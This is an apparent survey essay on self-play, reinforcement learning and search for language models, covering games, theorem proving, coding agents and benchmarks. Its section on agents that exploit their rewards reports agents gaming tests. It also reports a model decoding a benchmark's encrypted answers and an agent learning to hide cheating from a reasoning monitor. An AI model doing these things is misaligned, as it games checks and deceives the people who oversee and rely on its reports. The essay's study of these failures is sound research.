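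With so many variants, the model plays each one only a few times, which makes it harder to judge how much a win should count. Most games favour whoever moves first, and a win from the favoured side should count for less. SPIRAL compares each result with a running average for that game and side. GameSmith combines the average of the latest few games with a prediction based on the game's rules and size, so it can also make the comparison for a variant the model has never played.

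Qwen3-4B first learned to imitate games that the larger Qwen3-32B played against itself, which raised its average on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5 to 62.5. Training by self-play then added 2.4 points, bringing the average to 64.9. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating the stronger model. Imitating Qwen3-32B on other reasoning problems instead gave 60.8, and imitating it on SPIRAL's three games gave 60.6.

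In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) used self-play on board games to train separate networks like MuZero, rather than the language model itself. At each position, the network runs 50 simulations and records its chosen move, an alternative and a likely reply. A program replays these moves under the game's rules, discards any record it cannot reproduce, and turns the rest into written explanations for the language model to learn from.

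The language model's mistakes cannot enter this training data, which prevents the feedback loop seen in R-Zero. Qwen3-4B's average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6, and its win rate in games it had not trained on rose from 15% to 45%, though the gains varied between models. However, new problems no longer adapt to the model, and the method needs a game that a search program can master first.

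### Environments written by the learner

In SPADE, the proposer writes whole environments. Each is a Python program that tracks a situation, responds to the agent's actions and gives the reward, so a task can take many steps. The same model designs the environments and learns to act in them.

The designer also writes a hint that must not reveal the answer. The agent plays each environment with and without it, and the designer earns more when the hint makes a large difference:

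$$r_D(e) = \bar r_A(e \mid h) - \bar r_A(e)$$

Here $\bar r_A(e)$ is the agent's average reward in environment $e$, and $h$ is the hint. In one audio task the average was 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, a difference of 0.35. The difference is zero for an impossible task, because no hint helps, and for a task the agent has already mastered. In practice this difference makes up 40% of the designer's reward, and the rest depends on how close the agent's win rate is to a target range of 40% to 60%.

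To keep the environments varied, the designer starts from passages in a collection of 15,000 documents and also receives earlier environments that the agent did poorly in. Liu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on games made this way, then tested it on mathematics, science, programming and puzzles.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
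| SPADE without the documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE without the earlier environments | 53.2 |
| Fixed set of hand-written environments | 53.0 |
| Fixed set written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| Fixed set written by the untrained model | 51.4 |
| SPADE with an untrained designer and no earlier environments | 40.5 |

The comparison with GPT-5.5 is the most informative, because environments that adapted to the learner worked better than a fixed set from that stronger model. But four-fifths of SPADE's gain over the untrained model came from the puzzles, which most resemble the training games. Scores on competition mathematics rose by only about one point. In a separate experiment with simulated software tools, the score on one test of multi-step tool use rose from 62.0 to 75.9.

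Without the documents, variety collapsed, and at one stage the designer produced the same maze task 41 times in a row. The versions without documents or earlier environments peaked after about 111 of the 400 training steps, and the run with GPT-5.5's environments peaked after about 175. For SPADE and its altered versions, the table gives each run's best checkpoint, chosen by its average on these same tests, which favors the runs that later declined.

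### How close this comes to AlphaGo Zero

These systems have much of what made Go suitable for self-play. A code executor or game program can serve as an exact simulator and provide the reward, trials take little compute, and a proposer or a copy of the model keeps the difficulty roughly matched to the model's ability. But of the experiments above, only Molfetta and colleagues' uses search. In the others, the model learns from self-play only through the outcome of each attempt, whereas AlphaGo Zero also learned from the better move that search gave it at every position. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which also trains on generated problems, comes closer to AlphaGo Zero because it learns from its own search.

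Self-play also has a different goal in language models than in Go. A program that learns to beat a copy of itself at Go is getting better at its intended task, but training a language model on self-made problems, such as puzzles about reversed words, is useful only if the skill carries over to other tasks. Researchers still rely on human-written tests to find out whether it does. The main scores are averages of success per attempt, so they don't measure whether self-play widens the range of problems a model can solve.

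"Zero data" in these papers means no human-written training problems or answers. The base models had already learned from human text and code, and without that training the executor would reject nearly everything they proposed. The base model's earlier training also affects how much it gains. The coding version of Qwen2.5-7B started 3.6 points behind the general version in mathematics and finished 0.7 ahead. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall. These results support the version of the claim that combines human data with reinforcement learning, but they do not test whether experience alone would be enough.

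None of these results shows improvement that continues without a plateau. Absolute Zero's 7- and 14-billion-weight models were still improving after 200 steps on tasks like those they had practised, while the 3-billion model had levelled off. SPADE has the best evidence of lasting gains because its scores held up late in the 400-step run, but this is not evidence that they kept rising. The run was also short, with at most 2,400 environments and about 190,000 attempts, compared with 29 million games in AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run. A run ten times as long would help show whether SPADE has removed the plateau or only postponed it.

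## Search and learning in mathematics and algorithm design

Most of the self-play experiments left out search. Formal mathematics is a natural place to add it, because a computer can check every step of a proof. DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof adds search by combining a language model with AlphaZero's methods, and Hassabis calls it the most direct descendant of AlphaGo.

### Proof as a game

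Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A user builds a proof by entering tactics, short commands that each advance the proof by one step. After each tactic, Lean displays the known facts and the goals that still need proof.

In Lean, the statement "if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true" can be proved with four tactics. The first adds the assumption that P and Q are both true, leaving "Q and P" as the goal. The second splits this into two goals, Q and P. Both follow directly from the assumption, so each takes one more tactic. Lean rejects any tactic that doesn't apply, and its core program, the kernel, checks the finished proof.

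Lean therefore supplies an exact simulator and an exact reward, as the rules of Go do. But a proof has no opponent to keep the difficulty at the right level. A Go program chooses among at most 362 moves, whereas a program proving theorems can write an unlimited number of tactics, because tactics are text. Every Go game starts from the same empty board, while each new theorem is a separate starting position that someone has to state in Lean before a program can attempt it. Most mathematical problems exist only in ordinary language.

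### How AlphaProof learns

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which uses a language model with 3 billion weights. The model first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. It reads the current goals and, like AlphaGo Zero's network, produces a policy and a value. The policy suggests tactics, and the value estimates how much of the proof remains.

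Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher. If a tactic splits a goal $s$ into two goals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, the total reward from $s$ onward is

$$G(s) = -1 + \min\{G(s_1),\, G(s_2)\}$$

The proof above uses four tactics but scores −3, because only the longest branch counts. Hubert and colleagues note that this scoring encourages AlphaProof to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

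AlphaProof's tree search tries tactics in Lean, evaluates the goals they lead to, and spends more time on the promising ones. It can't list every possible tactic, so it samples some from the language model and samples more at important points in the proof. One successful tactic is enough to prove a goal, but if a tactic splits the goal into parts, every part needs its own proof. These parts are much like an opponent's replies in Go, where a player needs only one good move but must have an answer to every reply.

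To get enough training problems, the researchers used a version of Gemini to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Even a wrong translation is useful. If omitting the word "positive" makes a true statement false, AlphaProof can learn by disproving it, and Lean checks a disproof as reliably as a proof. In R-Zero, by contrast, the model received a reward for a wrong answer when the label was wrong.

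During training, a scheduling program assigns these statements with varying amounts of computing time and randomly selects whether to attempt a proof or a disproof. The network then learns from the successful attempts. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that, as in AlphaGo Zero, the visit counts at the end of a search provide an improved policy.

This training took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 TPUs running for 20 days. Hubert and colleagues repeatedly tested AlphaProof on problems kept out of training, with 4,000 search simulations each time. Its success rate started at the level of the model that had only imitated human proofs and rose steadily. The final version solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with 300 simulations, a rate earlier versions could not match even with far more search.

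The amount of search was the same in the first comparison, so the improvement must have come from reinforcement learning. However, the experiment doesn't test learning from scratch, because the model had already learned from human text and proofs.

### Learning during the test

AlphaProof can also train on a single hard problem after receiving it. A generator produces many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trains on them with the same reinforcement learning method. This helps with problems the model always fails, because an easier variant may give it a first success to learn from.

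The table shows how AlphaProof's results improved with more computation per problem. The Putnam is a competition for undergraduates, and the Olympiad problems exclude geometry.

| Computation per problem | Past Olympiad problems solved (%) | Putnam problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| 50 TPU-days of training on variants | 53.9 | 45.5 |
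| 500 TPU-days of training on variants | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Training on variants solved more problems than 12 hours of search, but it used at least 100 times as much computation, so these figures do not show which method would do better with equal computation.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days of training on variants of the problem, far longer than contestants have.

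Experts translated the five problem statements into Lean by hand for AlphaProof. Four of the problems required an answer as well as a proof, so the researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate hundreds of possible answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones before trying to prove the rest.

AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems. This fits its results on past Olympiad problems, where it solved 75.7% in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics. An exact checker therefore does not by itself make every part of mathematics equally easy to learn. The researchers had left geometry to another system because Lean's mathematical library lacked much of what Olympiad geometry needs.

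A year later, *Aristotle* (2025) reported gold-medal performance on the 2025 problems from a system that combined informal reasoning with a guided search for Lean proofs. Hassabis writes that an advanced version of Gemini's Deep Think mode also reached gold-medal level that year, using an approach inspired by AlphaGo.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, searches for better algorithms and mathematical constructions without using rewards to train its language model. It starts with a program to improve and a second program that scores the results. The language model generates changes to the code, the scoring program tests each new version, and AlphaEvolve stores the most promising versions and includes them in later prompts. This is an evolutionary search in which the language model's changes replace random mutations.

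For example, the task might be to place eleven points in a square with sides of length 1 so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. Each candidate program produces a set of points, and the scoring program measures the smallest distance between any two. Raising that distance from 0.35 to 0.36 counts as progress, so the search can improve in small steps. A proof checker rejects a nearly correct proof just as it rejects a bad one, so AlphaEvolve is better suited to constructions and algorithms than to proofs.

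The best-known discovery by AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's AI coding agent, is a new way to multiply matrices, an operation that takes up much of the computation in neural networks. The mathematician Adam Zsolt Wagner and colleagues, including Terence Tao, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Wagner reports in *Researchers tested Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve AI coding agent on 67 mathematical problems* that it improved on known solutions to about 20 of them.

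These results show that a system can make discoveries without reinforcement learning on the problem at hand. Reinforcement learning may still have been necessary, because the Gemini models that suggest the code may have been trained with it earlier.

### Three results from 2026

In 2026, AI systems moved from competition problems to famous open ones. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Smithsonian magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem with a million-dollar prize* calls the solution clever. Because the model was internal, outside researchers could not rerun it with less training or less thinking time to see which had mattered.

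The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down under these equations, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September, OpenAI proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and send messages within their group. They used about 130 billion tokens, an average of about 13 million each. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

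People guided the work at several points. OpenAI's staff chose the problem and told some groups to try to prove that the flow stays smooth and others to try to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents then took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity. In response, the staff moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. The staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the best ideas and pass them between groups. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

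OpenAI's account describes no tree search or value estimates like AlphaProof's, and Lean appears only after the agents had found their proof. The internal model had been in training since August 28, and a version with more training replaced it during the project. OpenAI did not disclose how much of that training was reinforcement learning or whether Lean supplied any rewards.

The origin of the idea is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had been using AI on a related problem that also involves an outside force. Buckmaster alleges, according to Scientific American, that OpenAI focused on this version of Navier–Stokes after hearing about their work. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents did not see the work before its release, but that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.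 The dispute is relevant here because choosing the right version of a problem can be a large part of solving it.

The third result is in number theory. Every whole number above 1 factors into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. For example, if the square root of −5 is included, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). A finite collection called the class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the average size of various parts of this group across many such number systems. One part, the 5-torsion, consists of the elements whose fifth power is the identity.

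In December, DeepMind proved that the average size of this part is exactly 2 for imaginary quadratic fields, the number systems obtained by including the square root of a negative number. A companion paper showed that the size of the class group is divisible by three for a positive proportion of quadratic fields.

Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) attributes both papers to Cogentic, a team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4. DeepMind says Cogentic made the initial discovery and the later advances under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, who also used another mathematical agent, Aletheia 2. Radar Digital gives no details of how DeepMind trained the model, how much computation the agents used, or what Pagano's guidance involved.

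### Which ingredient made the difference

A proof shows that a system can solve a problem, but not whether the decisive factor was pretraining on human mathematics, reinforcement learning, computation at answer time or human guidance. The pass@k formula also applies to $k$ agents working independently. If each has a small probability $p$ of finding a proof, the chance that at least one succeeds is about $1-e^{-kp}$, which depends only on the product $kp$. A hundred agents with a 1% chance each therefore have about the same chance of producing a proof, 63%, as 10,000 agents with a 0.01% chance each. A reader cannot tell from the proof alone whether a strong model made a few attempts or a weaker one made many. OpenAI's agents were not independent, because they shared ideas, and this sharing may also have been important.

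The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI called its internal model "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra without a controlled comparison. Running Astra with the same prompts, number of agents and time would help to measure the difference. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, OpenAI would have to repeat the project with the same model as it was before that training. The result for fluids without viscosity took only about 100 agents, which suggests that the model itself was strong.

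The 2026 results are stronger evidence than AlphaProof of what a combined system can achieve, but weaker evidence of what reinforcement learning contributes. All of these systems had access to human mathematics, through their training, their tools or both. Their results support the claim that human data, reinforcement learning and search work well together, but provide almost no evidence about whether experience alone would be enough.

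### From mathematics to AI research

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that AI research will follow the same path as mathematics. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and expects the resulting acceleration to produce systems as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel thinks AI's recent mathematical results came from extraordinary persistence and an ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and that much AI research needs the same qualities. For example, researchers already knew that attention, the main mechanism in today's language models, was useful before the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

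Patel also points to evidence that AI is already speeding up research. The evaluation organisation METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, mostly because of its use of AI.

One objection is that proof is only part of mathematics. Ord, in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, argues that human mathematicians will still have deep work to do until AI can choose good questions and invent new fields. Hubert and colleagues similarly note that AlphaProof works with a fixed library of concepts and does not build new theories. Patel accepts that there is little evidence that AI has these abilities but thinks AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings, while an AI company can use a better training method even if nobody understands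 why it works.

A more serious objection is that mathematics is unusually easy to check. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* notes that board games and video games also had readily available automatic feedback, and that AI reached superhuman performance in them with relatively little research. Rapid progress in mathematics would therefore be expected even if progress elsewhere stayed slow. Patel's own example of this unevenness is that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't replace a video editor.

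Whether AI research is closer to mathematics or to video editing depends on how well people can measure progress in it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers the critic Cindy Wu, who argues that much of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't exploit. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also argues that general learning methods tend to be useful well beyond the task that inspired them, giving as examples the transformer, which researchers developed for translation, and reasoning models, which they developed for school mathematics and simple programming.

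The history of these methods supports Patel's second point, but the measures are less dependable than a proof checker. Kaplan's figures for Claude show that models with almost the same prediction error can differ in ability. Testing a new training method can also take a long time because a short test may favour the worse option, as in the ScaleRL experiments. An AI system doing research will also have to choose between quick tests that can mislead it and long training runs that limit how many ideas it can try.

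## Observations of agents in software and virtual worlds

Unlike a mathematical proof, which is a single text that a checker accepts or rejects, most work on a computer takes many actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Developers now train language models for such work with reinforcement learning, so agents are a test of the method on tasks that are longer and messier than mathematics.

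### Training over many steps

An agent is a language model connected to a program, called a scaffold or harness, that lets it act. The environment might be a copy of a code repository in which one function gives wrong results. The model writes a tool call, such as a command to open a file. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the text that the model reads before its next call. After dozens or hundreds of calls, the model submits its changes and a set of tests runs. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. On a computer desktop, the actions are clicks and keystrokes, the observations are screenshots, and the final check might look for a particular file or setting.

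Developers often use a version of GRPO, which gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. In the earlier example, where two of eight attempts succeed, every action in those two gets +1.73, including a pointless look at an unrelated file, and every action in the other six gets −0.58. If the pointless action occurs once in each of the eight attempts, the positive and negative advantages cancel out. If it occurs only in a successful attempt, training makes it more likely although it didn't help. Such coincidences average out over many attempts, but long attempts contain more of them and also take longer to run.

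In July 2025, the research group Agentica and the company Together AI released DeepSWE, a coding agent they built by training Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning on about 4,500 programming tasks. The model could run commands, search and edit files, and submit its work, and it earned a reward only if the submitted code passed the tests. Training excluded attempts that reached the limit on time, steps or text length, because the model might otherwise have been rewarded for code that happened to be correct before the model submitted it.

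After 200 training steps, DeepSWE's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects, rose from 23% to 42%. Making 16 attempts at each issue and using tests and another model to pick the best one raised it to 59%, a gain nearly as large as that from training. The starting model, Qwen3-32B, had already gone through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, so the 19-point gain reflects only the additional training as an agent.

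At 512 attempts per step, the run comes to about 100,000 attempts over six days on 64 GPUs, or one every five seconds. AlphaGo Zero finished about 19 games a second. Software tasks can supply an automatic reward, but their trials already take much longer to generate than games of Go.

### How long a task an agent can finish

Developers of frontier models rarely publish comparisons like DeepSWE's, so outsiders mostly test finished systems. The best-known measure comes from METR. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The typical time of those who succeed becomes the task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that can be written as

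$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time, $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists its 80% horizon as only about 70 minutes. These figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.6. If the curve held at higher reliability, the model's 95% horizon would be about five minutes. According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), the 12-hour estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

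*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, reports METR's newest measurements, which use a suite with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of tasks that models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold each year. But most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

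The trend is more reliable than the one-week estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the earlier data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But the horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3 if the human completion times were systematically off.

Multiplying task length by a given factor also does not raise difficulty by a constant amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as the time a task takes humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

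METR built its original tasks to be self-contained and automatically scored, to make them fair to both agents and people. It compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours, because an experienced employee who knows the project would be faster. A week-long horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can replace an employee for a week.

### Games with unfamiliar rules

Software tasks draw on skills that appear throughout a model's training data. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 turn-based games released in March 2026, instead tests whether an agent can learn something new. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to try actions, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach that goal.

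ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a human baseline from about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, who played the games before the release. People can solve all of the games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. Counting actions matters because an agent could otherwise complete a level by trying every possible action.

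In early results on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to the blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 99.9% on the semi-private games, which are not published. The result depends heavily on the harness. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for it.

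| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | OpenAI's memory features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

With the memory features and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. Astra learned these games with less experience than a typical person, whereas MuZero needed more than ten years of play to learn each Atari game. Astra's result is much better evidence of generality than a collection of separately trained specialists would be.

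Astra's way of playing also resembles the older programs. It wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation and used them to plan. When another harness let it run code, it wrote its own models of the games and search algorithms. The models served as the simulator that AlphaGo Zero's programmers had supplied by hand. Astra could do this because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. ARC Prize says the games do not represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

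### SIMA 2 and practice without human players

DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, acts in 3D video games. It works from the screen image and uses a keyboard and mouse, without access to the game's internal state. It is built on a Gemini model. DeepMind trained it first on recordings of people playing, labelled with instructions, and then with reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check. The first SIMA completed 31% of its test tasks, and SIMA 2 roughly doubled that, coming close to the human rate. SIMA 2 also outperformed the first SIMA in games it had not trained on.

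In another experiment, SIMA 2 practised without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored the attempts. DeepMind used this experience to train the next version, which succeeded at some tasks the earlier version had failed. The cycle also worked in worlds created by Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates interactive environments from a description.

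This is close to the route that Silver and Sutton recommend, but it starts from human data. Recordings of human play gave SIMA 2 its first competent policy, and Gemini brought knowledge from human text. The reward in the self-improvement cycle came from another model's judgment, which can be wrong. DeepMind reported that SIMA 2 still struggled with very long tasks and precise movements, and could remember only a short stretch of recent play.

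### Why released systems cannot isolate reinforcement learning

As with the results in mathematics, an agent's success shows what the whole system can do, but not which part is responsible. To isolate one part's effect, researchers have to change that part and keep the rest the same. Repeated tests of the whole system can also show how fast such systems improve and where they fail.

ARC Prize compared Astra's scores with and without the harness's memory features. At high reasoning effort, these features raised its score from 54.8% to 99.9% without any change to its weights. Harnesses built by outsiders can matter as much. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one from July 2026, called Tycho, that scored 100% on the public games by having a model build and test a working copy of each game's rules. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare Astra with and without reinforcement learning,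 or tell whether it had practised on similar games.

The timing of progress provides a weaker clue. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reports that METR's horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, but every 135 days in 2025. The latest doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning over this period, and if that helped, one would expect faster progress. But ryan_greenblatt had thought that such a large expansion might produce a much bigger jump than it did. Pretraining, data and scaffolds were also changing, so the trend has several possible explanations.

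The same problem applies to failures. An agent that forgets an instruction may have a poor policy, or its scaffold may have dropped the instruction from the text the agent reads. DeepSWE's before-and-after comparison is therefore better evidence about reinforcement learning than Astra's much greater ability.

### Agents that exploit their rewards

An automatic check measures only part of what its designers want. If an agent can change the tests, detect them or guess what they cover, it can pass without doing the task. Suppose an agent solves a problem as intended in 5% of its attempts and exploits a loophole in 20%. Four-fifths of the rewarded attempts then use the loophole, and training makes the agent use it more often.

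METR found in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at a set of research engineering tasks, but in only about 0.7% of attempts at a broader set of software tasks. In one case, the model found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed and returned it as its own. METR suspected that the rate was higher on the research tasks because the model could see how the scoring worked.

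In March 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had decoded the encrypted answers to two questions in a published test of finding obscure facts on the web, after working out which test it was taking and locating the answers. Anthropic did not regard this as a failure of alignment, because nobody had told the model to restrict its search. The model was being tested, so it earned no reward that could strengthen the behaviour, but the same approach during training would have earned full marks.

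This is an objection to the whole route because a more capable agent can find more loopholes, and longer tasks offer more of them. Reinforcement learning would then produce agents that get better at passing checks without gaining the abilities the checks were meant to measure. The risk is especially high for tasks without an exact verifier, because a model that judges the work can also be misled.

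Developers reply that they can repair flawed checks, hide the tests from the agent and monitor its behaviour. In an OpenAI study from 2025, a second model that read the agent's written reasoning caught 95% of one kind of cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the agent's actions. When the researchers penalised the agent for reasoning that the monitor flagged, the agent learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. Monitoring therefore works best when developers do not train the agent against the monitor directly.

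METR corrects its measurements in a similar way. Models and people look for suspicious attempts, and reviewers rescore them. In its January update of the task suite, METR (2026) also changed or removed some tasks that were easy to exploit. Agents have kept improving even with these corrections, so exploitation has not stopped them from getting better at software work. This fits Byrnes's expectation that ordinary debugging will keep working for a while, but it is less reassuring about tasks for which nobody can write a good check.

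### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, there is reason to doubt the assumption that gains from reinforcement learning spread to tasks without a verifier.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. For each paper, the agents had six days, $3,000 in model credits, and separate credits for running experiments. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

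The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and spent less than half of their model credits. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold had nearly all the same problems, so the first scaffold is unlikely to be the main cause. Still, the experiment covers only two papers, and the graders had their own answers in mind and knew that an AI had written the submissions.

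Other groups have found the gap too. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, but it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR (2026) described Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step up on verifiable tasks and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks and that none met its standard for employees.

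In its November tests, METR also asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use. The staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same week, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original suite.

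Agents can complete some open-ended tasks. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It needed help once, after it lost track of where some login details were stored. The work was messy, but the goal was clear, and Apple's approval determined whether the agent had reached it.

The evidence that the gap is widening is weaker. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. This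 supports a widening gap, but it compares extrapolated scores on one set of tasks with measurements on another, over only a few months.

Performance on open-ended tasks is also improving. Newsroom America reports that METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". No one knows how many doublings of a time horizon that improvement corresponds to, so the two rates of progress can't be compared directly. The data firmly support the existence of a gap, but it is only plausible, not established, that the gap is growing.

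The cause of the gap is also uncertain. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result, so a gap would appear if its gains carried over only partly to other work. But open-ended work also tends to be longer, depend on unwritten knowledge, and be graded more strictly. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it scored their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from tests that were too easy to pass, in which case agents are also weaker at checkable work than their scores suggest.

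## Trials on physical robots

Trials are slower and harder to run on a physical robot than for any of the game programs described earlier. Developers can give a software agent more practice by starting more copies of its environment, but a robot practises in real time with one body, and a single attempt to fold a shirt can take three minutes.

### Why practice is expensive

Yao Maoqing, an executive at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, warned in July 2026 that a failed attempt can destroy a part or a whole machine. In Dong's report *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年*, Yao also estimates that leading language models may have over 10,000 times as much training data as robots do. Someone usually also has to put everything back before the next attempt. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took about 40 minutes to collect five minutes of data on the hardest part of plugging in an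 Ethernet cable.

Simulators can replace some of this practice, but they only approximate friction, contact and the response of motors. Physical trials also vary, even when the setup stays the same. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026), a table tennis launcher with fixed settings sent balls along very different paths because the balls and the launcher's wheels were imperfect.

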